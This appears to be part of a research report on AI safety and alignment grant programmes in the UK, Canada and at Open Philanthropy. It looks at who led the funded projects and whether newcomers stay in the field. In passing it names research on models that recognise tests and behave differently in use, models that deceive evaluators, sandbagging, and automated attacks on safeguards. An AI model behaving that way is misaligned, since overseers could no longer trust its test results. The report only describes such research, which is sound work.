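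Jin plans to use game theory to prove limits on misbehaviour when several AI agents work together. Security rules written for one system at a time may fail for such groups, because agents that are harmless alone could do damage together.

Of the 11 projects, Kahn's is the furthest from alignment and probably the closest to basic research that would look much the same under another funder. He proposes to study how neural networks learn using simulated data from particle physics. A physicist who runs a simulation knows the exact quantities that produced the data, and so can check whether a network has learned them or only a pattern that happens to predict well. With ordinary text or photographs, nobody knows the true underlying quantities. The project could improve our understanding of how models generalise, which alignment researchers need, but so do researchers who only want to make models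 more capable. CIFAR's summary doesn't mention any application to safety.

The announcements describe only what the four plan to do, so they can't be used to classify any of them by rank or safety background. Jin, Kong and Jiang hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, a title that CIFAR gives to researchers across a wide range of seniority. Amii describes both Toronto leads, Jin and Kahn, as chairs, but CIFAR does not give Kahn the title.

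At least three of the four Canadian winners therefore already had a connection to the organisation that funded their projects. These connections could have affected the selection, because the rules let each funder in the coalition score applications by its own criteria. But CIFAR's chairs include many of the country's best-known AI researchers, and a funder with no connection to them might easily have chosen the same people.

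### Leads who were already in the field

The Tübingen team are studying test awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. A model with this ability might behave well in tests and badly in use, which would make every other safety test less informative. The researchers plan to develop ways to measure and reduce test awareness. They will also publish recipes for "model organisms", models that researchers train to have a particular fault so that they can study it.

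According to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, Geiping has led a group there on safe and efficient learning since October 2023, so he was established before the call opened. Andriushchenko joined in September 2025 and set up a group on AI safety and alignment, and Abdelnabi joined in October to lead one on safe, cooperative AI systems. Both posts began after the call opened on 30 July, so they don't count as evidence under the cut-off rule. But an institute is unlikely to hire someone who has never worked on safety to run a safety group, so both researchers are very probably established.

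Their dates also show how the employment rule could accommodate people between jobs. Abdelnabi arrived after the 10 September deadline for first-stage applications but before the fund announced its awards. Either she joined the team later or the institute accepted a contract that had not yet begun. In both cases, she became a named lead when she had just started her own group, which is helpful at that stage.

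For its project, the non-profit LawZero is trying to build an AI system that is safe by design, which it calls Scientist AI. One part tracks where information came from and how far to trust it, so that the model can separate facts from opinions. Another proposes hypotheses, and a third checks them. These last two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it develops its own aims.

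The project's leader is probably established in AI safety, since safety is LawZero's main purpose. LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, sits on the Alignment Project's expert advisory board, as does Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research. The UK AI Security Institute says the advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus. It doesn't describe them as choosing the winners, and it told applicants that it would take conflicts of interest into account from the first stage. As with the overlap in Open Philanthropy's benchmark call, this overlap isn't much evidence of favouritism.

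In this sample, the insiders mostly build and test AI systems, while the newcomers mostly bring a theory from another discipline. Silverstein is a partial exception among the newcomers because she and Ganguli will run experiments on real models. Van Roy, who was established before the call, is also an exception because his project is mathematical theory.

The difference affects how soon anyone can judge the results. If the Tübingen group's methods fail to reduce test awareness, experiments should show it within the two-year grant. A theorem about incentives may be correct but prove irrelevant, and it could take much longer to find out. The fund stated no preference between theory and experiment, which makes sense if it wanted some projects that would still matter if something quite different replaced today's language models.

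Projects also differ a lot in size, which a count of leads doesn't reflect. The Tübingen grant pays for ten person-years of work, while a Canadian award of $165,000 might pay for one or two people for a year. If the newcomers tend to have smaller awards, their share of the money will be lower than their share of the projects. Most award sizes in the sample aren't public, so this is only a possibility.

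### A second round that did not open

When the UK AI Security Institute and the UK government announced the winners in February 2026, both said that a second round would open that summer. In March, a notice on the institute's *Our priority research areas* still gave summer 2026 as the expected date. By August, the notice on its *The Alignment Project* had changed, and stated that applications were closed and a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely.

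The institute didn't give a reason there, but it wrote on the same page that the first round awarded over £27 million to "over 60 projects". That is the whole fund as announced in February, so a second round would probably have needed new money. The wording also suggests that the final number of awards may be slightly above 60, which would lower the minimum shares in the count a little.

The change probably hurt newcomers to the field most. The institute had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals and reapply. The 41 shortlisted teams that were not funded had spent weeks improving their plans with a sponsor and would have been well prepared to do so. Irving's conference took place at the end of October 2025, after the deadline for full proposals, so any mathematician who decided there to work on alignment was too late for the only round.

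The institute expects to run other academic grant programmes, so professors who missed the first round may get another chance fairly soon. It is less clear whether those programmes will be open to non-profits like LawZero or to researchers without a university post.

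## Canada's AI safety Catalyst grants, 2025

Professors led all ten of the AI safety Catalyst grants that CIFAR announced in June 2025. Nine of the ten first-named leads held a federally funded Canada CIFAR AI Chair, and at least four were already established in AI safety. Each grant also supported up to two postdocs, and much of the money probably went to them. Only one of the four postdocs whose names are public had clearly worked on safety before.

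### Small grants for a broad idea of safety

The Canadian government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 and gave CIFAR C$27 million to run an independent research programme for it. Lowey (2025) reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that the programme would start with known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, misinformation, discrimination and loss of privacy. It would give lower priority to the possibility that AI systems far more intelligent than people might threaten human survival.

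Researchers could apply from 30 January to 27 February 2025. CIFAR had planned to fund at most six projects (Hemmadi, 2025, *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech's risks*) but chose ten. Each project received C$100,000 for one year, about half of what OpenAI offered a graduate student.

CIFAR's rules on who could lead a project in this call don't appear to be public. CIFAR had run general Catalyst grants for years, and the 2020 rules, in the University of Guelph's *CIFAR AI Catalyst Grants*, required at least two principal investigators from different institutions, one of them a Chair. CIFAR can't have required two leads for the safety grants, because six of the ten projects have only one. It may still have required a Chair, since every project has at least one.

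### Sixteen professors

*CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) names the leads of all ten projects, so this list is complete.

| Subject | Named leads | Chairs | Stage of first-named lead | Safety background of first-named lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting foreign disinformation | Matthew Taylor, Brian McQuinn | 1 of 2 | Tenured (probable) | Unclassified |
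| False information in knowledge graphs | Ebrahim Bagheri, Jian Tang, Benjamin Fung | 1 of 3 | Unclassified | Unclassified |
| Hidden reasons behind AI outputs | Yoshua Bengio | 1 of 1 | Tenured | Established |
| Privacy and explicit content in generative models | Mi Jung Park | 1 of 1 | Unclassified | Unclassified |
| Debate and social norms | Gillian Hadfield | 1 of 1 | Tenured (probable) | Established |
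| Automated attacks on language models | Gauthier Gidel | 1 of 1 | Unclassified | Established |
| Self-driving chemistry laboratories | Alán Aspuru-Guzik | 1 of 1 | Tenured | Unclassified |
| Safety checks for robots, coding and driving | Foutse Khomh, Lei Ma, Randy Goebel | 2 of 3 | Tenured (probable) | Unclassified |
| Programmers' control over AI coding tools | Jackie Cheung, Jin Guo | 1 of 2 | Unclassified | Unclassified |
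| Formal rules for AI agents | Sheila McIlraith | 1 of 1 | Tenured (probable) | Established |

Eleven of the 16 named leads are Chairs. Bagheri is the only first-named lead who isn't a Chair, and he shares his project with Tang, a Chair.

Holding a Chair doesn't imply tenure. The posts run for five years, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news site. Gidel told CIFAR in *Advancing AI research in Canada* (2025) that his first term had let him build a research group, and CIFAR renewed his Chair in 2025. He had therefore probably run a group for about five years. Universities decide on tenure at around that point, so he may or may not have had it.

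Two of the ten first-named leads are confirmed as tenured. MATS's *Provably safe AI* describes Bengio as a full professor, and Matter Lab's *Alán Aspuru-Guzik* says Aspuru-Guzik was a full professor at Harvard before he moved to Toronto. Hadfield, Khomh and McIlraith have each been professors for more than a decade and almost certainly have tenure. Taylor probably does too, but the only evidence is an article on a job site. If all four do, at least 60% of the first-named leads are tenured. Of the six leads not named first, CIFAR's list gives a rank only for McQuinn, an associate professor of politics and international studies.

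At least four of the first-named leads had worked on AI safety before the call opened. Bengio had been recruiting people worried about existential risk to work with him on generative flow networks, the method his grant uses. These networks learn to produce many answers, with better ones appearing more often, instead of only the best one. Hadfield had published on alignment since 2018. McIlraith had written papers on preventing AI systems from causing side effects that nobody thought to forbid, and Gidel had co-written a 2024 paper on attacks that defeat the safety training of open models.

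No project lead is confirmed as new to AI safety. Aspuru-Guzik, a chemist, looks the most likely newcomer among those listed first. McQuinn co-directs a centre on AI, data and conflict, so he is new to the field if safety means controlling AI systems, but established if it includes work on disinformation.

### The people on the payroll

The programme's co-directors said in June 2025 that the grants supported "emerging scholars". That description fits the postdocs on the list better than Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award. Training was also one of the government's aims. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* lists the development and retention of "highly-qualified personnel" among the expected results of its payments to CIFAR.

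The postdocs' salaries seem to come out of the C$100,000 grants. Davidson (2026) reports in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* that the programme awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025. Ten of these were Catalyst projects, which received C$1 million in total. The other two were research networks that received C$700,000 each, according to Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*. Together, these awards make up the full C$2.4 million, leaving nothing for separate fellowships.

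If a postdoc costs C$70,000 a year in salary and benefits, one postdoc would use 70% of a grant, and a project with two full-time postdocs would need money from elsewhere. Because the professors already have university salaries, most of the money probably paid for early-career researchers, although CIFAR hasn't published the projects' budgets.

In May 2025, for example, Amii advertised for a full-time postdoc to work with Taylor on CIPHER, the disinformation project, on a one-year contract (Amii's *Postdoctoral Scholar*). The grant was also for one year. James Benoit now works at Amii on detecting foreign disinformation, and *The Growing Threat of Online Disinformation in Canada* names him as a member of the CIPHER team.

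Three others are CIFAR AI Safety Postdoctoral Fellows at the Vector Institute, an AI institute in Toronto. Each works with a professor who leads one of the ten projects.

| Postdoc | Supervisor | Earlier field | Safety background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toryn Klassen | McIlraith | Logic and reinforcement learning | Established |
| Maria Ryskina | Hadfield | Language technology and neuroscience | Adjacent (borderline) |
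| Yeonghun Kang | Aspuru-Guzik | Computational materials science | New |
| James Benoit | Taylor | Computational psychiatry and data science | New |

Klassen was already in the field when he received his fellowship, having worked on side effects and on fairness over time (the Vector Institute's *Toryn Klassen*). Kang trained as a materials scientist in South Korea. Before joining Amii, Benoit ran business intelligence at a mental health organisation and founded an AI consulting company (Amii's *James Benoit*).

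Ryskina has a paper on "alignment" between language models and the brain, which here means that the two represent concepts in similar ways. She is a borderline adjacent case because studying how a language model represents concepts is close to interpretability. Someone who searched her publications for "alignment" might mistake her for an established safety researcher.

If every project hired two people, the four known postdocs are at most a fifth of the group, and they aren't a random sample. All three projects with a first-named lead at Vector have a known postdoc, but none of the four at Mila, the Montreal institute, does. This is probably because of which institutes list fellowship titles on their websites. The contrast with the professors is still large enough to be interesting, since at least two of the four postdocs were new to AI safety, while none of the 16 professors is confirmed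 as new.

Judged by its project leads, this programme would be among the most senior in its field, although a count of the salaries it funds might make it look like a training scheme. Both descriptions would be accurate. The professor usually decides what to study and whom to hire, so a count of leads is better for finding out whose ideas the funder backed, but it is a poor guide to who spends the year doing the research.

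Who leads a project is less clear than the June list suggests. The list names Taylor first, but the Calgary Journal's *Canadian researchers develop AI tool to fight online disinformation* (2026) describes McQuinn as one of CIPHER's leads. By April 2026 he was also chief executive of CIPHER AI, according to the University of Regina's *AI Disinformation, Deepfakes, and the Fight to Protect What Is Real* (2026). Lefaivre Škopac (2026), in *Amii Trust & Safety*, includes Benoit, Taylor and Park among the people leading Catalyst projects. Counting Benoit would add a postdoc to a list otherwise made up entirely of professors. This report doesn't count him as a lead because he wasn't on CIFAR's list when it made the award.

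### A call for social scientists and humanists

In October 2025 CIFAR opened a second call, *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety*, with very different eligibility rules. Each project could have one or two principal investigators. They had to hold faculty posts at Canadian universities, so postdocs, students and independent researchers could not fill the role. The lead investigator needed expertise in the social sciences or humanities, such as economics, law, history or philosophy. A computer scientist without that expertise could take part but not lead.

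The grants were worth up to C$70,000 a year for two years. Potential effects on society counted for 35% of the marks and originality for 25%, but the applicants' research record counted for only 15%, which should have helped people with little standing in AI. CIFAR also offered to introduce applicants to researchers in other disciplines, and up to 10% of the marks were for having a mixed team.

CIFAR again planned to fund six projects and funded more, this time eight. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) lists the winners.

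| First-named lead | University | Subject | Others on the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jean-François Godbout | Montréal | Using AI to correct false beliefs in English and French | 6 |
| Victoria Lemieux | British Columbia | Indigenous communities' governance of AI | 3 |
| Clemens Possnig | Waterloo | Combining people's preferences when training models | 2 |
| Semra Sevi | Toronto | Political persuasion by chatbots over repeated conversations | 1 |
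| Matt Ratto | Toronto | Teaching language models about social context | 1 |
| Jesse Perla | British Columbia | Certifying AI for professional work | 2 |
| Michael Inzlicht | Toronto | Simulated empathy in health care | None |
| Seth Wynes | Waterloo | Protecting public consultations from AI persuasion | 1 |

The eight teams have 24 members, but at most 15 can be principal investigators, because the rules allowed up to two per project and Inzlicht is working alone. Some of the 24 weren't eligible because they belong to companies, an Indigenous nation or American universities. CIFAR doesn't mark which members are principal investigators, so only the first-named leads can be counted. All eight leads must be faculty, but the list doesn't give their ranks.

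The new rule changed who was listed first. None of the eight project leads is listed as a Chair, compared with nine of ten in the first call. The only Chairs on the teams are Zhijing Jin, who works with Ratto, and Kevin Leyton-Brown, who works with Perla.

The call did less to change who was on the teams. Several social scientists worked with people who already knew the field or its funders, much as Silverstein did with Ganguli in the UK programme. Jin also leads one of the four Canadian projects in the UK Alignment Project, and Jin's group, the Jinesis AI Lab, has received C$8 million since 2025 from funders including Coefficient Giving. Possnig's project partner, Elliot Creager, won one of CIFAR's general Catalyst grants in 2024 for work on auditing AI models. Godbout's team includes Kellin Pelrine, a research scientist at the safety non-profit FAR.AI and a doctoral student whom Godbout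 co-supervises, according to Schmidt Sciences.

The second call may also have paid mainly for early-career researchers. Its budget rules allowed salaries and student costs, and C$70,000 a year is about enough for one postdoc.

### Keeping only the alignment projects

Most of these projects are about AI safety in a broad sense. CIPHER, for example, scans foreign media for dubious claims and passes them to a human fact-checker. It uses AI against a human adversary and isn't meant to change an AI system's goals or behaviour. Park's work on removing private information from training data and Aspuru-Guzik's "black box" recorder for automated laboratories are also useful for safety but have little to do with alignment.

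Three of the ten projects from June 2025 are clearly about alignment. Bengio wants to build a guardrail that monitors AI agents. Hadfield is using debates between agents to test and improve their reasoning about social norms. McIlraith is trying to turn descriptions of desired behaviour, such as a staff training manual, into formal rules that people can read and agents can follow.

Whether two more projects count as alignment work is debatable. Gidel uses automated attacks to find ways around a model's safeguards, a subject that both OpenAI and Open Philanthropy included in their alignment calls. Cheung and Guo want to help programmers understand and control AI coding tools. This fits the part of alignment concerned with human control, but their methods come mostly from software interface design.

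| | All ten projects | Five, including debatable cases | Three clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-named leads with a Chair | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| First-named leads tenured, confirmed or probable | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| First-named leads established in safety | At least 4 | At least 4 | 3 |
| Postdocs with public names | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Of those, new to safety | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If only the three clear alignment projects are counted, the programme looks much more like a grant to insiders. The share of first-named leads known to be established rises from 40% to 100%, and both new postdocs drop out, because Kang works on chemistry laboratories and Benoit on disinformation. The numbers are very small, and unnamed postdocs on Bengio's or Gidel's project could easily change the last row. Still, most of the evidence that Canada brought newcomers into alignment through these grants comes from projects about something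 else.

In the second call, only Possnig's project is clearly about alignment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback doesn't usually account for how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Possnig's team plans to use methods such as quadratic voting, in which casting n votes on one question uses n² credits. Someone with 16 credits could cast one vote on each of 16 questions or four votes on one question they care a lot about. The team also wants to stop people from exaggerating their preferences to influence the result.

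Ratto and Jin's project is a borderline case, since it aims to make models behave appropriately in different social settings. Inzlicht is studying whether a chatbot's apparent warmth leads people to trust bad medical advice, which could happen even if the model had no goals of its own. His project has "deceptive alignment" in its title, but safety researchers normally use that term for a model that pretends to share its developers' goals.

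## Whether researchers drawn in by grants stay

Counting new leads doesn't distinguish newcomers who write two papers on alignment and return to their old subject from those who stay for twenty years. Most of the grants in the five cases are too recent to show whether the newcomers they attracted will stay. An older Open Philanthropy call is a better test, because its awards date from April 2022 and were generally limited to two years, so most of the money had probably run out by 2025. At least five of the 24 recipients on the current list won another grant for safety work, but only Surya Ganguli's is recent enough to show that the recipient was still in the field in 2026. The remaining 19 recipients are unclassified.

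Research on science funding, little of which concerns fields like alignment, suggests that moving scientists to a new subject is expensive and that people who win one grant are more likely to apply for the next.

### The 2021–22 call

In the call, Open Philanthropy asked for projects on deep learning systems, the large neural networks behind most modern AI. It offered up to $1 million over at most two years to anyone, whether at a university, at a company or working independently. It wanted research on measuring dangerous behaviour, giving models useful human feedback when their work is hard to judge, interpretability, and making models truthful and honest. It distinguished truthful models, which avoid saying false things, from honest ones, which accurately report what they believe.

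Applicants also had to explain how a successful project would help prevent specific failures, such as a model learning to deceive the people who evaluate it, or otherwise make AI systems less likely to take power from humanity. Open Philanthropy said it would examine these explanations critically. This probably made relabelling harder than in NSF's programme, where a control theorist could write about safety without considering what goals an AI system might have.

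The grants covered single projects and were not renewable, although Open Philanthropy said it might invite people who did outstanding work to apply for more funding. This makes the call a fairly good test of whether researchers stay in alignment, since recipients who wanted to continue had to find new funding or work without it. They had to send Open Philanthropy a progress report every six months and a final report, but had no obligations after that.

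The current list, which Good Ventures updated in May 2025, totals $16,604,737. If the list of 24 names is complete, the average award was about $690,000. Twenty-three recipients were at universities or academic institutes. The other, Peter Clark, was at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit.

The first version of the list, on Open Philanthropy's own site, also had 24 names, but four of them (Monte MacDiarmid, Kevin Wang, Gabriel Recchia and James Payor) were listed without an institution. All four were gone by the time Open Philanthropy updated the total in March 2024, and three academics had been added. A fourth academic, Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel, was added later. In all, 28 people appear on at least one version.

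The entries include no reason for the changes. The four may have turned the money down, or received it through separate grants. They were probably the closest the call had to independent researchers, so a follow-up that began with the current list would cover almost nobody outside academia. It's hard to guess which way this would bias the result, because independent researchers have no salary to fall back on when a grant ends, but some have no other subject to return to.

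### A test for staying

A recipient counts as having stayed if, in 2025 or 2026, they published a paper they presented as AI safety research, took a post at a safety organisation, or won further funding for safety work. This includes people who left a university to work on safety elsewhere, but not those who left to build more capable models.

The test is lenient because one paper is enough to pass, and a paper from early 2025 could report work that the original grant paid for. Papers from 2026 are better evidence. The test also depends on how researchers describe their work, which matters a lot here because six of the 24 grants were for interpretability. A researcher could study the inside of neural networks before, during and after the grant, and mention safety only while a safety funder was paying.

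A grant may have helped researchers who had worked on alignment for years before 2022 do more of it, but their staying in the field can't be credited to the grant. A full follow-up would therefore measure the share of newcomers who stayed, and would need each person's publications from before the call, to identify the newcomers, as well as after it.

### Five recipients with later awards

| Recipient | Subject of the 2022 grant | Later safety award | Meets the test |
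|---|---|---|---|
| David Bau | Interpretability | Open Philanthropy follow-on grant | Not shown |
| Surya Ganguli | Interpretability | UK Alignment Project, 2026 | Yes |
| Tatsunori Hashimoto | Truthful and honest AI | Open Philanthropy benchmark call | Not shown |
| He He | Truthful and honest AI | Open Philanthropy benchmark call | Not shown |
| Daniel Kang | Human feedback | Open Philanthropy benchmark call | Not shown |

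"Not shown" means only that the later award was probably too early for the test. Bau's follow-on grant, $562,128 over two years for research on interpreting large language models, was already on Open Philanthropy's site alongside the first version of the list. The benchmark awards probably came in 2024. Any of these four people could easily pass the test with one recent paper.

| Stage in 2022 | Recipients | With a later safety award | Known to have stayed |
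|---|---|---|---|
| Junior faculty (probable) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Organisation staff | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Academic, stage unclassified | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 5 | 1 |

Hashimoto, He and Kang are in the first row because they were still assistant professors when they won their benchmark grants. The list itself gives no ranks. The share who stayed could therefore be anywhere from 4% to 100%, and the share with a later safety award is at least 21%.

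All five people were identified because they won something else, and this method can find people who stayed but not people who left. The first row is therefore not evidence that junior faculty are especially likely to stay. A proper count would require checking the CVs and publications of all 28 people.

The five cases still show what staying can look like. Four of the later awards came from Open Philanthropy itself, so they may reflect its satisfaction with its own grantees as much as the researchers' commitment to the subject. Ganguli's came from another funder, and he also changed topic, from interpretability to the optimisers that train models. Hashimoto, He and Kang moved from alignment to measuring what AI agents can do. They stayed in safety, but a stricter test might count them as having left alignment.

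Kang's place on the 2022 list also affects the count for the benchmark call. If he had received that grant by November 2023, he was already established in safety when the call opened. That would bring the number of established researchers among the call's first-named university leads to four out of ten.

### The missing rejected applicants

Even a complete follow-up would have no comparison group, because the names of the rejected applicants aren't public. This is a serious problem for a group chosen in 2022, because language models have since become central to computer science and many researchers have moved into safety without this grant. Some of the applicants Open Philanthropy rejected presumably did too.

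Suppose that 16 of the 24 recipients stayed, and that 12 of 24 similar applicants who were rejected are also working on safety. The grants would then have kept four extra people in the field at a cost of about $4.2 million each, though that money also paid for research. If only two of the rejected applicants were still working on safety, the grants would have kept 14 extra people. The number of recipients who stayed is therefore nearly meaningless without the number of similar rejected applicants who also work on safety.

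Open Philanthropy could find the corresponding number for unfunded applicants. It judged proposals in two stages, so it should have a list of people who passed the first and failed the second. They would make a reasonable comparison group, though probably a slightly weaker one than the funded group.

### Narrow winners and narrow losers

A Dutch funding scheme allows a much better comparison. Since 2000 it has given €2.4 billion to 3,660 researchers, including early-career grants of €250,000 for recent PhD graduates. Reviewers score the applications, and everyone above a cutoff gets a grant. Applicants just above and below the cutoff have nearly identical scores, so luck largely decides which of them win. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compares these two groups. The "Matthew effect" is the tendency for early success to bring more success.

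| Later outcome | Just above the line | Just below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 28% | 19% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in grants after the first one. They won more often, but their individual awards were no larger. They had no measurable advantage in publications or citations, so higher productivity doesn't seem to explain their later success. Reviewers may have been impressed by the earlier win, or the winners may have had more time to write a good second proposal.

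Part of the 16-point gap in winning mid-career grants arose because the narrow losers applied less often, though they were no more likely to have left academia or moved abroad. Among those who applied, about 44% of the narrow winners and 25% of the narrow losers succeeded. If the winners who applied had succeeded only as often as the losers who applied, about 15% of all winners would have won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of all losers. Applying more often therefore explains roughly a third of the gap, or about half if the calculation uses the winners' success rate for both groups.

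The most useful lesson for alignment probably concerns rejected applicants. Bol and colleagues suggest telling them how close they came, which costs a funder almost nothing. The UK Alignment Project gave no individual feedback to applicants it rejected in the first stage, and it held no second round. If the Dutch pattern holds, some applicants who narrowly missed will have concluded that alignment wasn't for them.

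The results don't show whether winners stay in a subject. A Dutch historian who won the first grant for work on medieval trade and the second for work on plague would count as a success both times. The scheme was also the main source of money for young Dutch scientists, whereas someone turned down for an alignment grant can often get a job at an AI company or find money for other machine-learning research. Rejection would then do less harm to their career, but might do just as much harm to their interest in alignment. And the Dutch applicants were at the start of their careers, while nearly all the identified leads in the five cases were professors, who don't need a second safety grant to keep their jobs if they have tenure.

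### The price of changing subject

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money it takes to get scientists to change what they study. The US National Institutes of Health usually let researchers propose any topic, but sometimes set money aside for a specific one. These targeted calls resemble alignment calls, since the funder chooses the topic and hopes researchers will move to it.

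Myers measured how similar each call was to each scientist's earlier papers. Two documents get a high similarity score if both often use topics that are rare elsewhere. He then modelled who applied, allowing for the number of competitors each scientist could expect. The data cover about 20 million scientist-call pairs, and the average chance that a scientist applied to a given call was about 5.5 in 10,000.

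In one version of the model, that chance rose by 17.5 in 10,000 when a call was one standard deviation closer to a scientist's earlier work, but by only 4.1 in 10,000 when the money on offer was one standard deviation higher. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of closeness has roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th.

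Myers also expressed the result in terms of funding, finding that scientists were about as willing to move one standard deviation further from their earlier work as to give up a fourfold increase in expected funding. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), which reproduces the abstract of an early draft, puts the amount at an extra $1 million a year.

A move of that size is small. One of Myers's examples is a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A close next project would be a dengue vaccine, and one at an average distance would be a vaccine for a monkey relative of HIV, both also in rhesus monkeys. The fourfold increase is what it takes for the virologist to choose the HIV-relative project over the dengue one.

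Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants paid at most $500,000 a year, and a Canadian Catalyst grant paid C$100,000. If getting researchers to change topics cost as much in alignment as in medicine, these grants could have drawn in almost no one. Either researchers moved into alignment for less money, or most of the winners' earlier work was already close to it.

Both are probably true. A single piece of equipment in a biomedical laboratory often costs more than $100,000 and may be useless for another topic, but a machine-learning researcher can study deception on the same chips they used to study translation. Some of the money it takes to draw medical researchers to a new topic may also compensate them for working on dull subjects, since NIH staff said they used targeted calls to fill gaps in areas where they had no active grants. Many people find alignment interesting. But learning a new literature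 takes time in any field, and the winners whose backgrounds are known often moved to topics close to their earlier work, as NSF's control theorists did, and as Li and Arora did when they applied the theory of deep learning to weak-to-strong generalization.

Myers's findings about who applies also have an implication for who stays. If it is hard to move into a field, it should also be hard to leave once someone has learned the new subject and hired students to work on it. Researchers from distant fields would then be harder to recruit but more likely to stay when the money ran out than those from neighbouring fields, who could return to their old work more easily. Professors with large groups complicate this, because they can keep their old research going alongside the new and easily drop the new part. The 2022 recipients could provide a test. If the argument is right, those whose work was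 furthest from alignment before the call should have stayed at a higher rate than those from neighbouring subjects.

Among the applications Myers used to study productivity, 19.5% of those to targeted calls came from new investigators, compared with 25.9% of those to open competitions. Targeted calls therefore seem to have attracted slightly more established researchers. This didn't necessarily make the money less effective. In his 2018 draft, Myers found the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be quite similar, and in the published paper he concludes that more productive applicants may more than make up for the extra cost of targeting.

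### Do outsiders do good work?

Researchers are more likely to stay if their new work succeeds. However, Hill and colleagues found that the further papers departed from their authors' earlier research, the less impact they had on average, a pattern they call the pivot penalty. A newcomer whose alignment papers attract less attention than their old ones has a reason to return to their previous field, particularly if they are an assistant professor whose university will soon decide on tenure.

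The penalty is an average over science and technology as a whole. In The Unjournal's public review, *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), the reviewer praised the paper's data and broad applicability but thought it explored the benefits of pivoting too little. The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain some of the pattern. If work in a new field just takes longer to find readers, the penalty would shrink with time, and a newcomer who left after two years would have left too early.

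A safety funder should care whether a newcomer's alignment paper is more useful than the one an existing alignment researcher would have written with the same money. The pivot penalty instead compares a researcher's work in a new area with work close to their old one. If an economist's paper on sandbagging has half the impact of one on auctions, the funder may still have spent its money well, because the auction paper would have done almost nothing for safety.

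A young field may also gain more from outsiders than these averages suggest. In an old field, a newcomer competes with people who have spent decades on the same problems and have already tried the obvious ideas. In alignment, some standard tools from other disciplines, such as the statistics of rare events in the UK programme, have hardly been used. A young field may also be easier to enter. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied what happened to fields in the life sciences when a prominent researcher died early. By Myers's account, scientists from neighbouring fields moved in, as one would expect if competition or gatekeepers had been keeping them out. Alignment has had less time to acquire gatekeepers, although a handful of funders and their advisers may play much the same role.

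This reply seems right about outsiders who bring a method the field lacks. It is weaker as a general defence of recruiting newcomers. OpenAI and the UK both had far more applicants than they funded, so by 2024 there was no shortage of people willing to work on alignment if they were paid. Outsiders can also make a problem more tractable by removing the part that made it important. For example, a theorem about an agent with fixed goals is little help if the difficulty is that nobody knows what goals a model has.

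Staying may matter less for this kind of contribution. Snodin studied how academic fields that aim to develop a technology become self-sustaining, meaning able to attract what they need to keep going. A field can do that while individual members come and go. If Bergemann and Morris returned to working on auctions, a follow-up would record two departures, but other people could still use their analysis of sandbagging.
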